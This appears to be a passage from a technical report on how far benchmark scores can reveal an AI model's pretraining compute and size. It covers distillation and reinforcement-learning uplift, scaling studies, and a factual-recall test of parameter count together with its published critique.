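DeepSeek also used R1 to improve six smaller models pretrained by Alibaba and Meta, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned each one on about 805,000 examples, most of them reasoning that an earlier R1 checkpoint had written and that ended in a correct answer. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, and each model was trained on the full set two or three times. By the usual counting rule, this took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining Olmo 3, which has the same number of parameters, took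 about 500 times as much. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55 points higher on AIME 2024 than Alibaba's own chat version.

Distillation also differs from RL when models are allowed many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had built from it by distillation, and the distilled model scored higher at every number of attempts, k. It had learned solutions that its base model could not find even with many attempts. Scores from many attempts might therefore still reflect pretraining after RL, but they would not after distillation.

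Distillation does not improve all skills equally, so a tester can look for uneven scores. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 26.2%, while Alibaba's chat version scored 81.9%. The distilled model was also worse at following precise instructions. A developer could fix these weaknesses with more fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did for R1, so good chat scores would not rule out distillation.

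Larger models still do better after distillation. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of DeepSeek's distilled models on simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the list got longer. The characteristic length of this decline grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.69, so a model with twice as many parameters could handle lists about 1.6 times as long. It was 26 numbers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 364 for the 70-billion-parameter model. All five had learned from the same examples, so the difference must come from their size and pretraining. The test can't separate those two, because the two smallest models start from Alibaba's specialised mathematics models and the largest from one of Meta's.

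An outsider who suspects that a model was distilled can't correct its benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gain from distillation depends on how strong the teacher model was. Closed developers hide their models' reasoning partly to prevent distillation, and Epoch AI thinks R1's cheap final fine-tuning illustrates why.

### Subtracting the uplift

The correction takes the straight-line estimate from one reference model and removes the uplift u from the score before converting it to compute:

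log₁₀P = log₁₀(reference compute) + (score − u − reference score) / slope.

The uplift has to be measured from the same kind of model as the reference models. These are ordinary chat models, so the gain from V3 to R1 is the one to subtract. Subtracting the larger gain from V3-Base to R1 would remove too much.

GPQA is the natural benchmark to use here because its slope, 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, is the best measured. Only two of the open-weight pairs above have GPQA scores for both the chat model and the reasoning model. R1 scored 12.4 points higher than V3, and the distilled Qwen model scored 17.2 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B. GPT-4o and its presumed successor, o1, are a third, less certain pair. They scored 49.9% and 75.7% in DeepSeek's comparison, a gain of 25.8 points.

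Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is a good test because its uplift is not among the three and its pretraining compute is known (about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP). It scores 57.5% on GPQA. The reference model, Llama 3.1 405B, scores 51% and was pretrained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Uplift subtracted | Corrected score | Inferred pretraining compute (FLOP) | Compared with the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 120 times too high |
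| 12.4 (V3 → R1) | 45.1% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 11 times too high |
| 17.2 (Qwen2.5 → distilled) | 40.3% | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 times too high |
| 25.8 (GPT-4o → o1) | 31.7% | 9.4 × 10²³ | about right |

Each of the three corrections removes most of the error, but they differ by a factor of 13. The best match is partly luck, because a score of 31.7% is not far above the 25% that guessing would give, and the slope stops holding at about that level.

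Olmo 3 is also about 16 months newer than Llama 3.1. At the yearly efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, the estimates should fall by a further factor of 2.5 to 11. Combining the smallest and largest corrections puts Olmo's pretraining compute between 9 × 10²² and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That range includes the true figure, but its top is more than 50 times its bottom.

This range is probably still too narrow. Three pairs give little information about how much the uplift varies among developers. If it follows a normal distribution, a 90% prediction interval for the next pair would run from about −4 to 41 points, which would widen the range by a further factor of several hundred. Differences in prompts between Epoch AI's tests and those of Ettinger and colleagues add more error. The yearly efficiency factors may also already include some gains from post-training, in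 which case the last step corrects for them twice.

Even if the narrower range were reliable, the check would catch only some false claims. If the Allen Institute had declared ten times its real pretraining compute, the check would have caught it, because 1.1 × 10²⁵ is about twice the upper limit. But it would have missed a claim of one tenth the real figure, 1.1 × 10²³.

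## Controlled experiments on pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers publish one base model and one or two models made from it, so comparing released models can't show what the same RL would have done to a base model with less pretraining, or what ten times more RL would have done to the same base. Researchers who want these comparisons have to train the models themselves, which they can afford only at small scale.

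### More RL on the same base model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, kept the base model fixed and varied the RL. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, much of it on a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning mathematics. Every 100 training steps they gave the model 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the pass rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

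R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL starts. A is the limit the pass rate approaches as RL compute grows, so A − R₀ is the most that RL can add. C_mid is the compute at which RL has produced half of that gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

In an example with R₀ = 20%, A = 61%, C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, the model would pass 28% of problems after 2,000 hours, 41% after 4,000, 53% after 8,000 and 59% after 16,000. Another 84,000 hours would add only about two points. Khatri and colleagues fitted the 61% ceiling for their best recipe, and B = 2 is close to their estimate of its steepness, but R₀ and C_mid are invented.

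Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000 hours. The new measurements closely followed the extrapolation. The full run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, though on newer chips and a much smaller model.

The ceiling depends on the RL recipe as well as on the base model. In the team's starting recipe, switching the network's final layer to more precise 32-bit arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Increasing the limit on each attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Three repeats of the same recipe put the error on the ceiling at about 2 points, so the 9-point gain is too large to be noise. Someone who saw only the two final scores could easily mistake the effect of more precise arithmetic for better pretraining.

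Khatri and colleagues also applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. They left the effect of pretraining compute to future work, and this comparison can't isolate it because the two models differ in size, architecture and training data.

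Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared seven sizes from one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained 63 models with RL on 50,000 mathematics problems, tested them on 500 held-out problems, and fitted

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, X is the amount of RL, in FLOP or training examples, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) is the intercept, which is lower for models that start out better. k(N) is the rate of learning, which rises with model size towards a limit of K_max, reaching half that limit at N = N₀. If k is 0.1, for example, ten times as much RL multiplies the share of wrong answers by 0.79, so a model that got 60% wrong would get 48% wrong.

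Larger models started with better scores and learned faster from the same amount of RL, but the gain in speed levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion model outperformed the 72-billion one at equal compute because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps. A formula fitted to the six smaller models closely predicted the 72-billion model's progress. Most of the larger models also wrote longer answers, so some of their advantage may come from extra compute at answer time. Because Alibaba had done the pretraining, Tan and colleagues could compare sizes but could not vary the pretraining within a size.

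The two formulas give different predictions for long RL runs. Khatri and colleagues' S-curve levels off at a ceiling below 100%, while in Tan and colleagues' formula the errors keep shrinking for as long as RL continues. Short runs can't be used to choose between them, because over a short run both look like a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The same split appears in other published results, among which Laber and colleagues list both saturating pass rates and steady power-law declines in error. The S-curve has the better evidence at high compute, because Khatri and colleagues trained long enough to see the curve flatten. Ord's 16 points per tenfold increase in RL compute is therefore best read as the slope of one stretch of a curve.

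### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes experiments that varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers used chess because they could control the whole training corpus, check every move exactly, and get useful results from very small models. They trained networks of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, following the same order of training stages as for a language model.

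1. In pretraining, the network predicted the next token in human games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each move took four tokens, and the full corpus had 54 billion.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learned to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. A 200-million-parameter chess model had produced these continuations.
3. In RL, the network attempted chess puzzles eight times each and received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The researchers used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1.

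The researchers removed every game that passed through a position in the puzzles, so the networks could not have memorised the answers. They ran RL on networks of four sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining, and fitted their law to 36 of these runs. They counted 10 operations per parameter for every token in an RL attempt, rather than the usual eight, because their version of GRPO also runs each attempt through a reference copy of the model.

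The law they fitted is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀C − 20).

R is the share of moderately hard puzzles that the network solves in one attempt after C FLOP of RL. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the network predicts moves in games it has not seen. f(L) is the value of R at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the researchers' chosen reference level, and it rises as the loss falls. g(N, T) is the gain in R per tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. The straight line approximates only the rising part of the S-curve, because most runs were too short to reach a ceiling.

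The researchers published the constants of f for several levels of RL compute, which makes it possible to calculate scores for two hypothetical networks with different pretraining losses:

| RL compute (FLOP) | Score with a pretraining loss of 0.50 | Score with a pretraining loss of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 10% | 17% |
| 10¹⁸ | 17% | 32% |
| 10¹⁹ | 20% | 38% |
| 10²⁰ | 24% | 43% |

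Better pretraining raises both the score before RL and the gain from additional RL compute. A network with a pretraining loss of 0.50 gains about 4 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and one with a loss of 0.45 gains more than 5. The gap between them widens from 7 points before RL to 19 points after it. In the researchers' fit, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 takes about 28 times as much pretraining compute, even with the best balance of parameters and tokens, because the part of the loss above a floor of 0.412 is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.25.

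Scores also tracked pretraining quality more closely after RL than before it. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score had a magnitude of 0.92 before RL and 0.99 after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. An exponential curve explained 70% of the variation in scores before RL and 98% after it. The researchers disclosed a fault in how the fine-tuned models handled positions in long sequences, which may account for some of the noise before RL.

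Pretraining also seems to raise the ceiling. The researchers could estimate ceilings only for the ten runs of the 20-million-parameter network, because larger networks would have needed about ten times more RL compute per run. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss.

The law also predicted runs that the researchers had left out of the fit. When they left out one run at a time and predicted it from only its size and token count, the typical error was 1.9 points. When they left out every run of the largest network, the error rose to 4.8 points, which is the best indication of how accurate the law would be beyond the sizes tested.

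When the three larger networks could try each puzzle 16 times, more pretraining often raised the share of puzzles they solved at least once, while RL barely changed that share and sometimes lowered it slightly. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the network more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that previously had less than a 5% chance, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

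The researchers then tested the pattern on text. They pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with more pretraining again improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. The model's size was fixed, so the test doesn't measure the effect of parameter count. If every answer had reached the maximum length, RL would have taken at most about 8% of the compute used for the full pretraining run.

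The researchers warn against using their constants as predictions for language models, because chess has a vocabulary of 81 tokens, allows an exact check on every move and requires no knowledge of the world. They add that the straight line holds only for the range of RL compute they measured, and that the estimates of g are noisier than those of f.

### EvoLM's language models

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 language models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch. They pretrained the models on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web text, then on up to 50 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, and then applied fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. The table compares models that had the same mathematics text, fine-tuning and number of RL examples. The compute figures follow the usual counting rule and include the mathematics text. The scores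 are averages over two sets of mathematics problems.

| Parameters | General text (tokens) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 11.3% | 15.7% |
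| 4 billion | 160 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The model with the most pretraining compute scored highest after RL, but the model with the second most scored lowest. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens of general text had seen too little text for its size. The smallest run in the table used a quarter as much compute and scored higher before and after RL. Doubling the larger model's general text raised its score after RL from 15.7% to 27.8%, while doubling the smaller model's text from 80 to 160 billion tokens did not help. Qi and colleagues estimate that returns start to diminish at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

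RL added 4.4 to 6.0 points to every model in the table, and the gain had no clear relation to pretraining compute. In the chess result, by contrast, better pretraining also increased the return to RL. Pretraining compute varies less here, by about sixfold, and Qi and colleagues gave every model the same number of RL examples, so the larger models used more RL compute. Noise could also hide a small increase in the return to RL.

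The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens of general text, and it scored 6% on a set of school mathematics problems. With an added pretraining stage of 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, the same model scored 21%. That stage increased pretraining compute by 31%. No increase in general text in these experiments raised scores as much, and without the mathematics stage RL could lower them.

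More RL stopped helping after 8 to 16 passes through the same 100,000 problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose at first but began to fall after only four passes. At eight passes, it was still 9 to 13 percentage points higher than before RL for each model in the table. The chess networks showed almost no such gain, so a score over 16 attempts is not a safe measure of pretraining on its own.

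Qi and colleagues also found that checkpoints from the middle of a long pretraining run can give misleading results. On the easiest MATH problems, a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a longer run scored 1.4%, while a model trained for only 40 billion tokens scored 3.0%. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end of pretraining, and the intermediate checkpoint had missed that stage. The chess study largely avoids this problem because each chess network completed its own schedule, and each checkpoint of the mathematics model was trained on 5 billion more tokens at a falling learning rate.

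Qi and colleagues list as limitations that their models had at most 4 billion parameters, that they trained on mathematical reasoning and not on coding or tool use, and that they used only one RL algorithm, PPO.

### Working back from a score after RL

If pretraining raises both the starting score and the return to RL, a score after RL should still be evidence about pretraining, provided the RL compute is known. The chess results allow a rough estimate of the effect. A network with a pretraining loss of 0.45 scores 43% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. By the fitted formulas, with the same RL compute, a network with ten times more pretraining compute would score about 53%, and one with a tenth as much would score about 30%. The difference is roughly 11 points per tenfold increase in this range.

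At that slope, an error of 1.9 points changes the estimate of pretraining compute by a factor of 1.5, and one of 4.8 points by a factor of about 2.7. Epoch AI's score-based method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for ordinary models, so RL need not make the estimates much worse if the tester knows how much RL the model received.

If the RL compute is unknown, most of that precision is lost. Increasing RL compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP raises the same network's score by about 11 points, as much as using nearly ten times the pretraining compute would. A developer could therefore overstate its pretraining compute by a factor of nine and still match the claimed score by doing a hundred times more RL than it reported.

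RL compute can't be reliably estimated by assuming that developers choose the best split between pretraining and RL, because scores hardly change near that split and a very different one can give nearly the same score. Under the chess law, the best share for RL is about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter network and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. In practice, RL compute has ranged from less than 0.01% of pretraining compute to several times pretraining compute.

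Knowing the RL compute also isn't enough if the training recipe is unknown. The chess networks all had the same corpus, fine-tuning and RL method, which removed most of the differences between one company's models and another's. Pretraining loss is a proxy for compute only within such a set. Between companies, a better corpus can lower the loss or raise the mathematics score without extra compute, as EvoLM's mathematics text did. A tester would have to calibrate on models with similar data, RL and answer lengths, and few developers disclose all of these.

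Very heavy RL might make it easier in one respect to infer pretraining compute from a benchmark score. Near the ceiling of the S-curve, a sixfold difference in RL compute changes the score by only a couple of points, so the tester no longer needs to know the RL compute precisely. The score then depends mainly on the ceiling, which depended on pretraining in the chess runs and on the RL recipe in Khatri and colleagues' runs.

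### From small models to frontier models

The largest chess pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and EvoLM's largest model in the table used 5 × 10²¹. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 600,000 times the chess figure and 7,500 times EvoLM's. A slope measured at such small budgets can't be used to correct a frontier model's score.

Better pretraining seems likely to lead to higher scores after RL at larger scales too. This result appeared in chess and in the 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, and Tan and colleagues, who trained models of up to 72 billion parameters to convergence, found that larger ones did better. The evidence that better pretraining also increases the return to RL is weaker. The increase faded beyond 32 billion parameters in Tan and colleagues' experiments and did not appear in EvoLM. For frontier models, it seems safer to expect that better pretraining mostly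 raises scores by a similar amount however much RL is applied.

RL in one subject may raise or lower a model's performance in others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a planning task, Qwen's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

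Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to the strategies a model already prefers. They had a language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, and found that RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more common, and the model then also uses them more often on similar-looking problems in other subjects, whether or not they work there. The result therefore depends on the base model as well as the training problems.

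They also tested how well fitted curves predict scores later in training, and found that the accuracy of the predictions depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested. Frontier developers train on mathematics, code, tool use and much else at once, in proportions they keep secret. A calibration from open models might still work for mathematics, where every study here found that RL raises scores, but there is less reason to trust it on a benchmark of planning or general knowledge.

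## Factual recall as a measure of model size

Correcting a benchmark score for the effect of reinforcement learning (RL) requires information that developers rarely publish, such as how much RL a model received and which base model it started from. This information would be unnecessary for a test whose scores barely change with RL or long reasoning. Questions about obscure facts come closest to such a test, because without search tools a model can answer them only from what its parameters stored during training.

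A factual recall test estimates how many parameters a model has, not how much compute went into pretraining it. Estimating compute from the parameter count adds a good deal of error.

### Why obscure facts need parameters

A model can multiply two numbers it has never seen together because one short procedure covers every case. No procedure gives the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine, so the model must either store the answer (1810) in its parameters or guess. General knowledge narrows the guess to a span of about 500 years, and picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits of information, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls such facts incompressible because no improvement in training methods can shrink those 9 bits.

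Li, who works at Pine AI, uses estimates from earlier experiments of how much a parameter can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used artificial facts and estimated about 2 bits, while Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a network with 671 billion parameters could hold 1.3 to 2.7 trillion bits, or roughly 170 to 340 gigabytes. Some of that capacity goes to grammar and reasoning skills.

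This limit alone gives almost no information about a particular model's size. The answers to 1,400 questions, at 9 bits each, total 12,600 bits, which would fit in about 6,300 parameters. Web text mentions a few subjects constantly and most hardly ever. Factual recall still indicates size because models learn the often-repeated facts first, and larger models learn more of the rare ones. A correct answer about an obscure museum is therefore evidence that the model also stores a huge number of better-known facts, unless someone deliberately taught it that answer.

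*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a separate study of how well models recall scholarly references, supports the pattern. Accuracy followed an S-curve in a combination of the logarithm of the parameter count and how often a topic appears in training data. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on topics with few citations. The curve explained only 60% of the variation across 16 dense models.

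### How the test works

Li assembled 1,400 questions, of which GPT-5 wrote 401. About four-fifths of GPT-5's questions were easy whatever difficulty the prompt specified, since a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 are about individual computer scientists. Full marks on those require the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A correct area alone earns half a mark, which limits the reward for a lucky guess. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by rule, and also researchers in machine learning, whose work is unusually common in training text.

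Li uses six "landmark" models to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. Each question goes into the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly. If a larger landmark then gets it wrong, Li drops it as probably ambiguous. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six landmarks missed.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that knows the answer | Parameters | Example of a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | The capital of Norway |
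| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | The composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | The founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | The first publication year of the journal *Cancer* |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | – | The country of the mountain Tadekho Hill |

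An automated check for shared names and other ambiguities removed 89 questions, leaving 1,311. One of Google's Gemini models grades the answers. Wrong answers and refusals score zero, and the overall score A is the average of the seven tier scores.

Li tested 201 models and fitted a straight line to 93 open-weight ones, whose sizes run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242,

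where N is the total number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores 15.9 points higher. To estimate the size of an unknown model, a tester solves for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.8%, which gives about 640 billion parameters. It has 671 billion.

Most estimates are less accurate than that. Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions fell within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval extends about 3.2 times in either direction, so DeepSeek-V3's score alone would put it between 200 billion and 2 trillion parameters. Some large models fall outside the interval, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, though the estimate from its score is 1.5 trillion. The interval is also too narrow for the largest closed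 models, because Li had very few open models of a trillion parameters or more to fit the top of the line.

### Old and new models of the same size

A usable measure of size should give old and new models with the same number of parameters about the same score. Li checked this for the new test and four familiar benchmarks, using developers' published scores.

| Test | Models compared | Variation explained by size | Change at constant size (points per month) |
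|---|---|---|---|
| Li's knowledge test | 93 | 91% | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI used for many of its compute estimates, rose by about 24 points a year among models of the same size, while scores on the two factual tests barely changed. Denain's slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so one year of the GPQA Diamond rise would look like a hundredfold increase in compute.

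In a separate fit to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that scores on the knowledge test rose 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. The rise would have been about 1.29 points a month if knowledge per parameter had followed the "densing law", an earlier finding that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. The interval excludes that rate but allows a slower drift. At the top of the interval, scores would rise 4 points a year, which would inflate size estimates by a factor of 1.8 annually. Calibrating on models two years older than the target could then overestimate its size by a factor of 3.4, about as much as the whole prediction interval allows.

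SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, does nearly as well in the table, but that result is based on only the ten models whose developers chose to publish a score. It is also too hard for small models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, gets about 3.5% right, so SimpleQA can't distinguish it from smaller models. Li's easier tiers solve that problem. For larger models, SimpleQA could provide an inexpensive second estimate of model size.

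### The first version and the critique

The first version of Li's paper drew wide attention for estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two independent researchers then reran the code and found two errors that together account for most of that number.

One discrepancy between the paper and its code concerned scoring. The first version subtracted a full mark for every wrong answer, to discourage bluffing. A small model that got 20 of a tier's 200 questions right, got 100 wrong and declined the other 80 would score (20 − 100) / 200, or −40%, for that tier. The paper stated that such negative scores stood, but the code raised them to zero. Small models bluff more than large ones, so this floor raised their scores most and flattened the calibration line, which made a high score correspond to a much larger model. For the old penalty, Li's current paper reports a slope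 of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters with the floor and 29.5 without it. Ten extra points therefore mean a model about four times as large with the floor and about twice as large without it.

The questions were also flawed. The critics flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else in the database. One question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys had changed the answer.

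Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line fitted the open models less well than the original. The critics took the sixfold drop as a sign of how much the result depends on scoring choices, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

The author, Li, accepted this in a public reply. Li listed twelve combinations of reasonable choices, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

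The current version drops the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A penalty of a quarter of a mark fits the open models slightly better and narrows the interval from a factor of 3.2 to 2.6, but Li prefers no penalty because it leaves nothing for a researcher to tune. The choice of penalty matters most for models that behave unusually when they don't know an answer. A penalty of two marks raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

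The critics confirmed that factual recall at a given model size had not improved over time. This held under both scoring methods and when they allowed for differences between developers and model families. They also thought that measuring size through memorised facts was sound in principle.

The current paper's text and its full table of results disagree about Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Scout. In the text, the largest error is for Nemotron-70B, estimated at 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size. The paper attributes this error to heavy post-training. The table gives an estimate of 86 billion, only 1.2 times the actual size. The table matches the published formula, so the figures in the text are probably left over from an earlier calculation. If so, Nemotron-70B is not evidence that post-training inflates the estimate.

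### What reasoning adds to recall

By Denain's slope, the 12.4-point gain on GPQA from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 is equivalent to an elevenfold increase in pretraining compute. The score on Li's knowledge test rose by only 1.5 points, from 68.8% to 70.3%, which raised the estimated size from 642 to 793 billion parameters. This 1.2-fold increase is well within the test's ordinary error.

Distillation had little effect on factual recall either. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, scored 57.2%, compared with 56.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same architecture and size. By contrast, fine-tuning on R1's outputs had raised a Qwen model's AIME scores by 55 points.

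Models that can switch long reasoning on and off allow a more general check. Across 30 such pairs, Li found that thinking mode raised the score by 2.3 points on average, which corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in estimated size. Scores rose in 18 pairs. The average hides large changes in both directions:

| Model | Actual parameters | Change in score with thinking (points) | Estimate without thinking | Estimate with thinking |
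|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | +17.3 | 181 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | +3.1 | 422 billion | 663 billion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | −0.2 | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | −1.8 | 1.5 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Undisclosed | +14.6 | 100 billion | 850 billion |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Undisclosed | −11.0 | 1.1 trillion | 225 billion |

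V4 Pro's size estimate differs by a factor of 12 between its thinking and non-thinking modes. Nearly all of the error is in the non-thinking estimate, since the thinking estimate is too high by a factor of only 1.4. A model can't recall a fact it never stored, so when the two modes disagree, the higher score is usually the better guide to size. Li's table of closed models therefore lists the higher-scoring mode.

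It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model recall facts, since remembering a founding year has no intermediate steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model the same 2,000 questions with reasoning on and off, taking 1,000 from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple templated questions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and computed pass@k, the measure Yue and colleagues used for mathematics. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often grew with more attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, reasoning almost doubled pass@k in some cases.

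This differs from what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics, where RL helped models with one attempt but not with 256. The two studies made different comparisons, since Yue and colleagues compared a base model with its RL-trained version, while Gekhman and colleagues changed only the mode of a single trained model. Still, the result from Gekhman and colleagues means that a tester can't remove the effect of reasoning on recall by letting the non-reasoning mode try many times.

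Part of the gain from reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with about 27.9% with the model's own reasoning. Filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to hurt.

Part of the gain from reasoning comes from related facts that the model recalls before answering. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, a model answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. Recalling related facts can also reduce accuracy when some of them are false.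 On SimpleQA, 41% of reasoning attempts whose recalled facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact.

Weaker models gained relatively more from reasoning than stronger ones, so a calibration correction measured on a 32-billion-parameter model would be too large for a frontier model. It is safer to test every model with and without reasoning and compare scores within each mode.

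### Training a model to remember better

Most RL so far has rewarded mathematics and code. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether RL could target factual recall directly. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and rewarded it for answering correctly without access to documents. Each of its eight attempts at a question earned a full mark for an exact match and half a mark if the right answer appeared within a longer one.

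Accuracy on unseen TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The gain partly carried over to other datasets, such as Natural Questions, where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, which asks about much rarer facts, the score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant.

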